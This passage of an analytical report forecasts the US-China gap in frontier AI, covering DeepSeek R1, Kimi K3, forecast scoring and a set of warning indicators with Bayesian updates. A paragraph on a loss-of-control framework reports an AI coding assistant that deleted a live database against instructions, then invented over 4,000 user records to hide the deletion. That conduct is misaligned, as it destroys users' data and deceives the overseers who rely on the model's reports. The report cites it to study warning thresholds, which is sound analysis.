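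| Imports | Poor: agencies did worse on countries that imported a lot | Chips, including smuggled ones | Probably, with the same weakness |
| Inspections | Good: stricter rules went with better estimates | Outside tests of models | Only for models that testers can reach |
| Formal promises | Good, especially the limits a government refused to accept | A developer's release policy | Weakly: a company can change it in a day |
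| A test explosion | Nearly unmistakable, but too late to prevent anything | A public release | No: a developer can test a model without anyone noticing |

The finding on imports is surprising, since a supply chain that crosses borders should be easier to follow. Bollfrass cites A. Q. Khan, who supplied Pakistan's programme and later sold the technology to others. British and US intelligence watched his purchases from the beginning and still underestimated Pakistan. Agencies also did worse on larger and more complex programmes, despite having more information about them. Both results are reasons for caution about customs data on chips.

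The largest difference is that bomb material cannot be copied. Every new nuclear state needs its own supply, so monitors could concentrate on the few kinds of plant that produce it. In AI, if others can copy the first developer's model, only that developer has to do the equivalent work. Nuclear experience therefore helps more with questions about leadership than with questions about spread.

### DeepSeek R1

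On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before answering. Shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell 17% on 27 January, cutting its market value by about $590 billion. The main facts investors were reacting to had been public for weeks.

| Date | Public sign | What a careful reader could have inferred |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | DeepSeek releases V2 and starts a price war in China | The company can run good models cheaply |
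| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI releases o1-preview, its first reasoning model | Rivals now know that the method works |
| 20 November 2024 | DeepSeek opens a preview of R1 to the public | A Chinese reasoning model exists ten weeks after OpenAI's |
| 26 December 2024 | DeepSeek publishes V3 and its parameters, with a paper that puts the cost of the training run at $5.6 million | The base for a strong reasoning model is ready |

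The third and fourth signs should have been enough to expect something like R1. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) later gave V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o combined scores of 94.1 and 95.5 on four tests from that period. At least one specialist, OpenAI founding member Andrej Karpathy, read V3 correctly on the day it appeared. He wrote that the training budget was remarkably small but that leading laboratories would still need large clusters of chips.

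The evidence is mixed on how much of the shock was about capability. DeepSeek's paper showed R1 narrowly ahead of o1 on several tests, such as 79.8% against 79.2% on a mathematics competition. But Cloutier and colleagues, using their own selection of tests, found R1 about 12 points behind at the start of the reasoning era, and no open model closed that gap until May 2025. They also say that nobody did economically valuable work with R1. That is an exaggeration, but R1's practical importance did fade quickly.

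Price mattered more. DeepSeek's R1 was free in an app that also showed the model's reasoning, while OpenAI hid the reasoning of its o1 model. Developers paid $2.19 per million output tokens for R1, compared with $60 for o1.

But Nvidia's fall makes most sense as a reaction to cost. If a top model needed only $6 million of computation, American companies might be buying far too many chips. The blogger thezvi explains in *On Kimi K3* that people were comparing the cost of one training run with the entire budgets of American laboratories. DeepSeek's paper said the figure left out earlier research and experiments. Investors had also overlooked that anyone running R1 would need chips, quite possibly Nvidia's.

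So specialists had collected the signs and in some cases understood them. The failure was by investors and officials who had not been following Chinese AI and then misread a month-old number. American companies released several stronger models over the next two weeks, and chip shares soon recovered.

### Kimi K3

Before Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, most estimates put China, or open models generally, four to twelve months behind the frontier. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* used outside data to put the gap for open models at four to eight months. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, written after Anthropic's Mythos Preview had shown a large jump in hacking skill, cited an estimate of seven months for Chinese models.

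On 5 May, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed that other leading laboratories were one to three months behind Anthropic and that Chinese models were "maybe six to 12 months behind" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Jamie Dimon and Dario Amodei sidestep question*). He was discussing the tens of thousands of software flaws that Mythos had found, and he said defenders had roughly that long to fix them. The phrase "most dangerous cyber capabilities", which often accompanies the estimate, is Axios's paraphrase.

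Ten weeks later, Kimi K3 outscored all but two American models on one popular index, and those two were only a few weeks old. The news report *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, who wrote that the gap had closed to "something approaching a matter of weeks". Axios presented the release as a sign of how quickly any American lead could shrink. Moonshot's own announcement was more cautious, conceding that Kimi K3 still trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall.

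Others doubted the headlines within days. On release day, Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) warned that early scores and viral demonstrations might overstate how well the model did real work. Jack Clark, who co-founded Anthropic and so had a commercial interest in the answer, reported signs in *Import AI 465* that Moonshot had tuned the model to well-known benchmarks. The first informal hacking tests gave mixed results. One private test placed Kimi K3 close to GPT-5.5, which is almost as good as Mythos at complete attacks, while a security researcher found it worse than Grok 4.5 on most of his own tests.

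#### Did the tests refute Amodei?

The answer depends on what "behind" means. Amodei was telling defenders how much time they had, so the natural reading is that he expected a Chinese model to match Mythos between early November 2026 and early May 2027. A July release could prove him wrong only if it already matched Mythos.

Kimi K3 did not, as joint tests by UK AISI and CAISI showed a week after the announcement. These results are preliminary, and the model's overall cyber rating comes from a single benchmark because Moonshot's hosting limited what the testers could run.

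One result does count against Amodei. Kimi K3 completed the simulated network attack once, which no model had done before April. Measured by the first complete run, Chinese models were about three months behind, not six. However, the network had no defenders and was deliberately built with a way in.

If Amodei instead meant a backward gap, the better evidence against him came from GLM-5.2, an older Chinese model. AISI measured a four-month lag for it on short hacking tasks, which is below his range of six to twelve months. However, the model's lag on the longer attack and Epoch AI's later cyber estimate are both near the bottom of that range. The tests therefore did not refute him, but they suggest that six months was a better guess than twelve.

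The comparison may also overstate the American lead for defenders' purposes. UK AISI and CAISI tested American models with their outer safeguards switched off, and the public can't use them that way. Kimi K3, as supplied, helped with attacks. A criminal might already prefer a weaker Chinese model that helps to a stronger American one whose safeguards block the request.

#### Who was surprised

There were clear public signs of Moonshot's progress before Kimi K3. In November 2025, CAISI called the company's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model and said that the number of strong Chinese developers was growing. By April 2026, Kimi K2.6 ranked sixth of 67 models on a web programming leaderboard, according to *Kimi K2.6 matches open Qwen3.6 Max and DeepSeek V4* (2026). As thezvi points out, Kimi K3's preliminary score on Epoch AI's general index was exactly on the existing Chinese trend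 line, so a straight-line extrapolation from earlier releases would have predicted it.

Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, reports that many people in Washington still had not expected the US lead to shrink so far. Even Fedasiuk told Chow that he didn't think anybody truly knew what was going on. Government testers had collected signs of the trend, but policymakers seem to have missed it and then misread a single data point.

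### Scoring forecasts of the gap

Only a few forecasts of the US-China gap are specific enough to check. One of the best is a prediction in State of AI Report's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?*, made in the 2025 edition and due for grading in October 2026: "A Chinese lab overtakes the US-dominated frontier on a major leaderboard". The explanation names two suitable leaderboards. A win on a narrow task does not count, and the lead has to survive routine updates.

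Whether the prediction came true depends on these conditions. Kimi K3 took first place on a leaderboard for front-end programming, which would satisfy the prediction on its own but not the explanation given with it. Chinese models were behind in both July and December on the overall index of Artificial Analysis, one of the two named sources.

| Date | Forecast or estimate | Result by 5 December 2026 |
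|---|---|---|
| Late 2022 | Some experts: the US is three years or more ahead | Much too long: a Chinese model passed GPT-4 after 14 months |
| 2025 | State of AI Report: a Chinese laboratory leads a major leaderboard | Probably wrong |
| 5 May 2026 | Amodei: Chinese models are 6 to 12 months behind | Unresolved on the forward reading |
| 18 July 2026 | Fedasiuk: the gap is approaching weeks | Supported by one index, contradicted by Epoch AI's index and the cyber tests |
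| July 2026 | thezvi: at least 4 months, most likely about 6 | Close to Epoch AI's index, which gives 4.4 to 6.1 months |

In the table, the forecast from 2022 overestimated the lead, and the ones from 2025 and July 2026 underestimated it. The table can't show who is the better forecaster, because it has so few cases and several of the estimates are of the same model.

None of these forecasts included a probability, so none can receive a Brier score. A scorable version of Amodei's estimate might be "Will a Chinese model equal Claude Mythos Preview's published result on ExploitBench, in a test by CAISI or AISI, before 5 May 2027?" It specifies the model, test, tester and date, so a forecaster would only have to add a probability.

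AI forecasters who write down their forecasts can discover most of their errors within a year, rather than the ten years it took the nuclear analysts of 1957.

### Ordinary releases mistaken for turning points

Since R1, commentators have kept looking for another "DeepSeek moment". thezvi lists ten candidates between R1 and Kimi K3. Nine were Chinese products, including new versions of DeepSeek and Kimi, and the tenth was GPT-5, which alarmed people who thought American progress had stalled. He thinks none fundamentally changed the competition.

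The nine Chinese products give a rough base rate of 1 in 11, or 9%. This comes from adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, a common way to estimate the chance of something that has not happened yet. The true rate could be as high as 28% without making nine failures in a row very unlikely. thezvi, who chose the list, is a critic of such excitement, so a fairer list might give a higher figure.

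Suppose an analyst starts with a 9% probability that a new release is a turning point. If turning-point models have a 90% chance of excellent scores on public benchmarks and ordinary good models have a 60% chance, such scores raise the probability only to 13%. Matching the current American best on a held-out test might have chances of 50% and 5%, and would raise the probability from 9% to 50%. These numbers are invented, but they show why an analyst should wait for the outside tests, which in Kimi K3's case meant waiting seven days.

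Release dates also distort comparisons between laboratories. R1 appeared just before a group of American releases, so investors compared DeepSeek's newest model with American models that were about to be replaced. Cloutier and colleagues also describe a slower cycle, in which a closed laboratory introduces a new method, as OpenAI did with reasoning models, and others take months to copy it. Comparisons made late in that cycle make the followers look as if they are about to overtake the leader.

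Measurements by Cloutier and colleagues are also the best argument against dismissing each release as routine. Open models took 8.5 months to match the first reasoning model. In the present era of AI agents, Kimi K2.6 took 4.8 months to pass Claude Opus 4.5, and GLM-5.2 took six months to pass GPT-5.2. Cloutier and colleagues see the time halving with each era, and another halving would mean convergence under the definition used here. But there have been only three eras, and the time fell by less than a third if GPT-5.2 is the starting model. Kimi K3 also outscored Fable 5 on their tests, yet they still prefer Fable for their own work. Even so, several releases that are each on trend can add up to a large change when none of them is a turning point.

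Overreaction can also do harm. thezvi complains that after every strong Chinese release, some people conclude that the United States should sell China more chips or that American laboratories should remove their safety filters. He opposes both policies, though others would consider them sensible. But a government that adopts either because of a leaderboard result may find that the result has changed a month later, after the chips have been sold.

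The latest possible warning came in December 2026. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that Moonshot's new open model reached the level of a closed American model within 93 days, which by itself would count as convergence. It also puts the model 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models on the Artificial Analysis index. Both figures can be right if the American model was not the strongest available, so analysts should identify that model before changing any forecast.

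## A working set of indicators for 2027 and rules for revising it

Existing warning frameworks for AI mostly track how capable or dangerous models are becoming, with much less attention to who else can obtain them. A warning system for diffusion can therefore borrow their methods but needs its own indicators.

### What the existing frameworks cover

The framework closest in form is in *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. It applies the indicator method to the danger that people will no longer be able to restrain or correct an AI system. Its seven indicators are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of the wrong goal in unfamiliar situations, and gradual drift in behaviour. Its warning scale runs from Level 0, with no indications anywhere,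 to Level 5, where controls have failed and harm is widespread.

All seven indicators describe what a model does. None would change if a developer published the model's parameters or a foreign state stole them, although either event would put the model beyond its developer's control.

The scale also shows how much a rating can depend on exact wording. In 2025 an AI coding assistant deleted a live database against instructions, then invented more than 4,000 user records to hide the deletion. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues count three of their indicators in this case. Their description of Level 4 lists widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm. The database incident meets all of these conditions except the first. If Level 4 requires all four, the incident belongs at about Level 2, but if any one is enough, the world reached Level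 4 in 2025. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues take no position on the current level and leave specific countermeasures to later publications.

In RAND's review of the pace of AI progress, Sarma and colleagues find that nobody has real-time indicators that would give early warning of rapid gains in capability. They suggest tracking novel reasoning, automation of AI research, economic usefulness, investment in computing, and skills that matter for national security. These indicators would show how fast the frontier is moving, but not how far behind the followers are.

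They also advise against "trip wires" that automatically set off a policy. AI systems have already passed many thresholds that once seemed remarkable, and governments did not change policy dramatically after any one of them. So when one of the triggers below is met, someone must reassess a forecast, but officials still decide the policy.

CAISI and UK AISI, the US and British government testers, supply the best measurements of the lag, but they test only existing models. UK AISI estimates that the gap in cyber skills is narrower, but cautions that this does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Their results do not cover chip supplies, theft or a developer's plans for its next release.

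Intelligence agencies may know about all three. In *Applying AI to Strategic Warning*, Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy (2025) call strategic warning the main job of intelligence analysts and ask whether AI could help. They found that no AI system could reliably predict geopolitical crises, partly because crises are rare and partly because individual leaders' decisions are hard to model. They write about wars and coups, but AI diffusion also depends on individual decisions, since a few executives and officials decide whether to put a model's files online. Outsiders also cannot check most of what the agencies know. In November 2026, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint investigation of Chinese AI models, which has a classified annex.

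### The indicators

The bands below are judgements about the likelihood ratio when an indicator reaches its trigger. Weak means under 2, moderate means 2 to 5, and strong means above 5. A reading short of the trigger is weaker evidence. Lead time is roughly how far ahead of the change the sign would appear.

| Indicator | Answers it separates | Band | Lead time | Ease of faking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
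| Lag on held-out tests | Convergence or widening lead from steady lag | Strong | 0–3 months | Strength is hard to fake, weakness easy |
| Difference between developers' and outsiders' results | Convergence from steady lag | Weak | 0–1 month | Easy |
| China's share of new computing power | Widening lead from convergence | Moderate | 6–18 months | Hard, though smuggling hides some |
| Overseas computing access | Widening lead from convergence | Moderate | 3–12 months | Fairly easy, through intermediaries |
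| Domestic chip output | Convergence from widening lead | Moderate | 9–24 months | Easy to exaggerate |
| Flagship release interval | Widening lead from the other two | Moderate | 3–9 months | Easy to lengthen, hard to shorten |
| Detected distillation | Convergence from widening lead | Weak | 1–6 months | Easy to hide |
| Confirmed theft of parameters | Convergence from the other two | Strong | 0–6 months | Hard to fake, easy to hide |
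| Flagship parameters released or withheld | Broad from restricted access | Strong | 3–12 months | Hard, if someone tests the files |
| Cost of running last year's frontier capability | Broad from restricted access | Weak | 0–6 months | Easy, through subsidised prices |
| Independent developers close behind | Broad from restricted access | Moderate | 6–12 months | Fairly hard |

Each indicator also needs a source, a trigger fixed in advance and a date on which somebody must look at it.

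| Indicator | Source | Trigger | Next review (2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lag on held-out tests | CAISI, UK AISI | 2 months or less, 14 or more, or a change of 3 on an unchanged set of tests | 31 March |
| Difference between results | CAISI and developers' papers | Over 6 months, or under 1 | 31 March |
| Share of computing power | Epoch AI | Under 7% or over 15% for two quarters | 30 June |
| Overseas access | US licensing records, data-centre hosts | Chinese customers regain almost none, or most, of what they lost | 31 March |
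| Domestic chips | Epoch AI, suppliers' accounts | Huawei makes under 2% or over 8% as much computing power as Nvidia | 30 June |
| Release interval | Dated test results | No new Chinese best by 30 April | 30 April |
| Distillation | US developers | Two developers separately report large campaigns against current models | 30 June |
| Theft | Courts, governments, victims | A court or two separate investigators confirm it | 31 March |
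| Parameters | Daily check of download sites | Two leading Chinese developers withhold flagships for 90 days, or the files perform far worse than the paid service | 31 March |
| Running cost | CAISI, UK AISI | Cost per successful task changes tenfold in a year | 30 June |
| Developers close behind | Epoch AI | Fewer than two, or more than five, within 3 months of the best downloadable model | 30 June |

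#### The three strongest

A held-out lag of two months or less deserves a strong rating because measurement error alone would seldom produce it if the true lag were well inside the steady range. A reasonable guess for the probability of such a reading is 60% under convergence, 10% under steady lag and 2% under a widening lead. The usual reading of about six months is much weaker evidence.

Withheld parameters are strong evidence only if the delay is long and more than one company is involved. In the earlier example, Z.ai's two-week delay in August 2026 gave a ratio of about 2, and a three-month delay gave about 17. The second part of the trigger covers companies that follow MiniMax in publishing a model without its most sensitive skills.

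Confirmed theft had a ratio of about 9 in the earlier example on the value of questions, but theft will rarely be confirmed. Its value as an indicator also depends on when the theft happened, because stolen parameters give the thief only one model. A theft in January 2027 might close the lag for a few months, but the lag might reopen by December.

#### The three weakest

Developers usually report higher scores than outside evaluators do, regardless of how the lag is changing. Sarma and colleagues cite research showing that outside evaluators often get much lower results, and they give the American example of Meta entering a specially tuned version of Llama 4 Maverick on a popular leaderboard. The difference between developers' and outsiders' scores is more useful for deciding how far to discount the next announcement than for forecasting who will lead.

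Distillation saves followers money in every future, and the number of reported cases depends partly on what American companies look for and disclose.

Running costs fall for both open and closed models. In April 2026 CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, with GPT-5.4 mini, a small closed model from OpenAI with a similar overall rating. DeepSeek was cheaper on five of seven tests, costing between 53% less and 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini across the full set. Users could therefore get fairly recent capability cheaply even if no one published a model's parameters.

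### The readings of late 2026

The starting probabilities for the end of 2027 are the invented ones used earlier, and the chances in the table are judgements. The indicators are in three groups because many share causes.

The first group is test scores. The most useful lags measured in 2026 were about four to eight months. The House report cites an American developer's finding that the newest open-weight model from Z.ai (also called Zhipu) could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, released five months earlier. The House Committee on Homeland Security concludes that the assumption of a safe six-month lag no longer holds in cyber security. That may be right, but five months still counts as a steady lag, and Epoch AI measured six to seven. A headline such as "China closes the technology gap with the US", from ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), gets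 no separate weight unless the article contains a new measurement. The number of developers close behind also gets no separate weight, because the same tests identify them.

The second group combines computing power, rented chips, domestic chips and release intervals. China's share of computing power is about 10%, Huawei's output is small, a new rule restricts rented chips, and several Chinese companies expect delays. These readings favour a widening lead only slightly over a steady lag, because even a complete freeze on Chinese computing power would probably leave the lag at about 10 months by the end of 2027.

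The third group is copying. Distillation is common, and nobody has publicly confirmed a state's theft of a frontier model.

| | Widening lead | Steady lag | Convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| Chance of the test scores | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Probability after the tests | 22% | 64% | 15% |
| Chance of the computing and release readings | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Probability after both groups | 32% | 61% | 7% |
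| Chance of the copying readings | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.85 |
| Final probability | 32% | 62% | 7% |

(Some rows add up to 101% because of rounding.)

Grouping the signs has a large effect on the result. If an analyst treated the four signs in the second group as independent and gave each one the same chances of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, the final probability of a widening lead would be 63% instead of 32%. A widening lead would become the most likely outcome without any new evidence.

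The result also depends on the starting view.

| Starting view | Start (widening / steady / convergence) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No preference | 33 / 33 / 33% | 40 / 47 / 13% |
| Recent history will continue | 15 / 75 / 10% | 14 / 83 / 3% |
| US controls will hold China back | 60 / 30 / 10% | 61 / 36 / 3% |
| China is about to catch up | 15 / 35 / 50% | 21 / 57 / 22% |

The evidence from late 2026 barely changes the probabilities of the observer who trusts export controls, but it cuts the last observer's probability of convergence by more than half. It therefore gives some reason to doubt convergence but hardly any to choose between a widening lead and a steady lag.

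For the spread question, suppose the observer starts with an 80% chance of broad access. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot published Kimi K3's parameters under a custom licence. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 after its delay, but MiniMax left some capabilities out of its new model. Together, these releases might be 50% likely under broad access and 40% likely under restricted access. Having several developers close behind might be 70% likely under broad access and 50% likely under restricted access. The constraint on Chinese computing power points towards restricted access because the best downloadable models are Chinese. It might be 40% likely under broad access and 55% likely under restricted access.

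The combined ratio is only about 1.3, which raises the probability of broad access from 80% to 84%. An observer who started at 50% would reach 56%. Models already available for download cannot settle the question, because a downloadable model must match the frontier of December 2026 by the end of 2027. In October, the best downloadable model still only matched the frontier of the previous spring on Epoch AI's cyber measurements. Broad access therefore requires at least one strong new release with its dangerous skills intact.

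### Rules for revision

1. **Fix triggers before the data arrive.** The written entry should give the likelihood ratio for reaching the trigger and for not reaching it. A published 90-day limit invites a company to wait 89 days, so the analyst should record shorter delays too.

2. **Retire saturated tests.** GPT-3 scored about 43% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, in 2020. GPT-4 scored 86% in 2023, and many later models clustered in the high 80s. A workable rule is to drop a test from the lag calculation once the best models from both countries score above 90%. By that rule, all three mathematics tests in CAISI's April suite should already have gone. The old and new suites should run side by side for one quarter, so that analysts can tell a change in the lag from a change of tests.

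3. **Log false alarms and misses, along with the quiet periods.** The first entry could be Z.ai's delay in August, a false alarm for restricted access. Suppose a strong indicator should give a false alarm in no more than one quiet quarter in ten. Even a sound indicator would then have a 34% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, so a single error is no reason to change its band. The chance of two or more is only 5%, which is low enough to justify moving the indicator down. The log should also record what officials did, in case their response prevented the event.

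4. **Review key assumptions every quarter.** Three need an entry now: that China's lag depends on advanced chips, that public models are close to the best in existence, and that Chinese companies will keep publishing. A review should not wait for a new product name. UK AISI found that a later version of Mythos Preview completed a simulated network that no model had beaten before, in three of ten attempts, without any new model release.

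5. **Keep a hypothesis for the unforeseen.** An entry for "some other cause" belongs among the explanations for China's lag. Analysts should turn to it if, for example, a developer with few known chips suddenly matches the frontier on held-out tests, with no trace of copying.

6. **Never change a weight and read it on the same day.** An analyst who can adjust the weights after seeing a surprising result can produce almost any answer, as the choice between grouped and ungrouped signs shows. A new weight should apply from the next quarterly reading. If it corrects an urgent mistake, the analyst should publish the forecast under both the old weight and the new one, and a colleague who did not propose the change should do the calculation.

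### Who receives the warning, and what they do

Early warnings have not always led to early action. The House Committee on Homeland Security notes that a congressional committee warned about equipment from Huawei and ZTE in 2012. American carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. Removing downloaded AI models would be harder, because users can rename them and build them into other products.

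Officials should therefore agree on responses before the warning comes. The levels below apply the earlier rule for when a probability is high enough to act.

| Level | Chance of the change | Cost of a needless response, compared with a miss | Export-control officials, for convergence | Cyber defenders, for broad access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: Routine | Under 10% | – | Read the quarterly note | Read the quarterly note |
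| 1: Check | 10–25% | One-ninth | Pay for a second held-out test | Test the newest downloadable model against their own systems |
| 2: Prepare | 25–50% | One-third | Draft rules and consult allies privately | Plan emergency repairs and list the software most at risk |
| 3: Act reversibly | 50–80% | Equal | Impose restrictions that expire | Shorten deadlines for installing security fixes |
| 4: Commit | Over 80% | Four times | Seek permanent rules and money | Replace systems that nobody can fix quickly |

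At the Level 1 threshold, nine out of ten responses will prove needless. This is acceptable because a needless response is only a ninth as bad as a miss, and because Levels 1 and 2 involve no public announcement that people could learn to ignore. Every level above 0 should lapse after 90 days unless a new reading renews it.

On the late-2026 readings, convergence is at Level 0 and broad access is at Level 4. The observer who started at 50% would put them at Level 1 and Level 3. On convergence, the two observers would disagree only about whether to buy another test. On broad access, defenders have reason to begin now under either view. The House report describes breaches at South Korean banks in September and October 2026 in which, according to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool with a DeepSeek model.

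The warning should go to a named official in each office, who confirms receipt and replies with a decision. It should give a probability, a date, the change since the last warning and the observation that would change the probability most. Part of a warning might read, "The chance of convergence by 31 December 2027 is 7%. Panel members' estimates range from 3% to 22%. A held-out lag of two months or less would raise the main estimate to between 37% and 49%, depending on how much weight the older tests keep." The range lets the official see disagreement of the kind that Israel's leaders never heard about in October 1973.

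Warnings about a strong new model should go out sooner than the quarterly note. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wants the Commerce Department to publish a national-security assessment within 72 hours of any major release, according to a Chinese translation in Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026). It also wants the US cyber security agency to issue alerts and companies to share threat information through a common centre.

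Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's parameters within 11 days of announcing the model. UK AISI and CAISI reported preliminary results after a week, which left defenders about four days. An assessment within 72 hours would have left about eight days but relied on fewer tests. A sensible compromise is to send a Level 1 notice within 72 hours that lists the tests still running, and to wait for held-out results before issuing a higher level.
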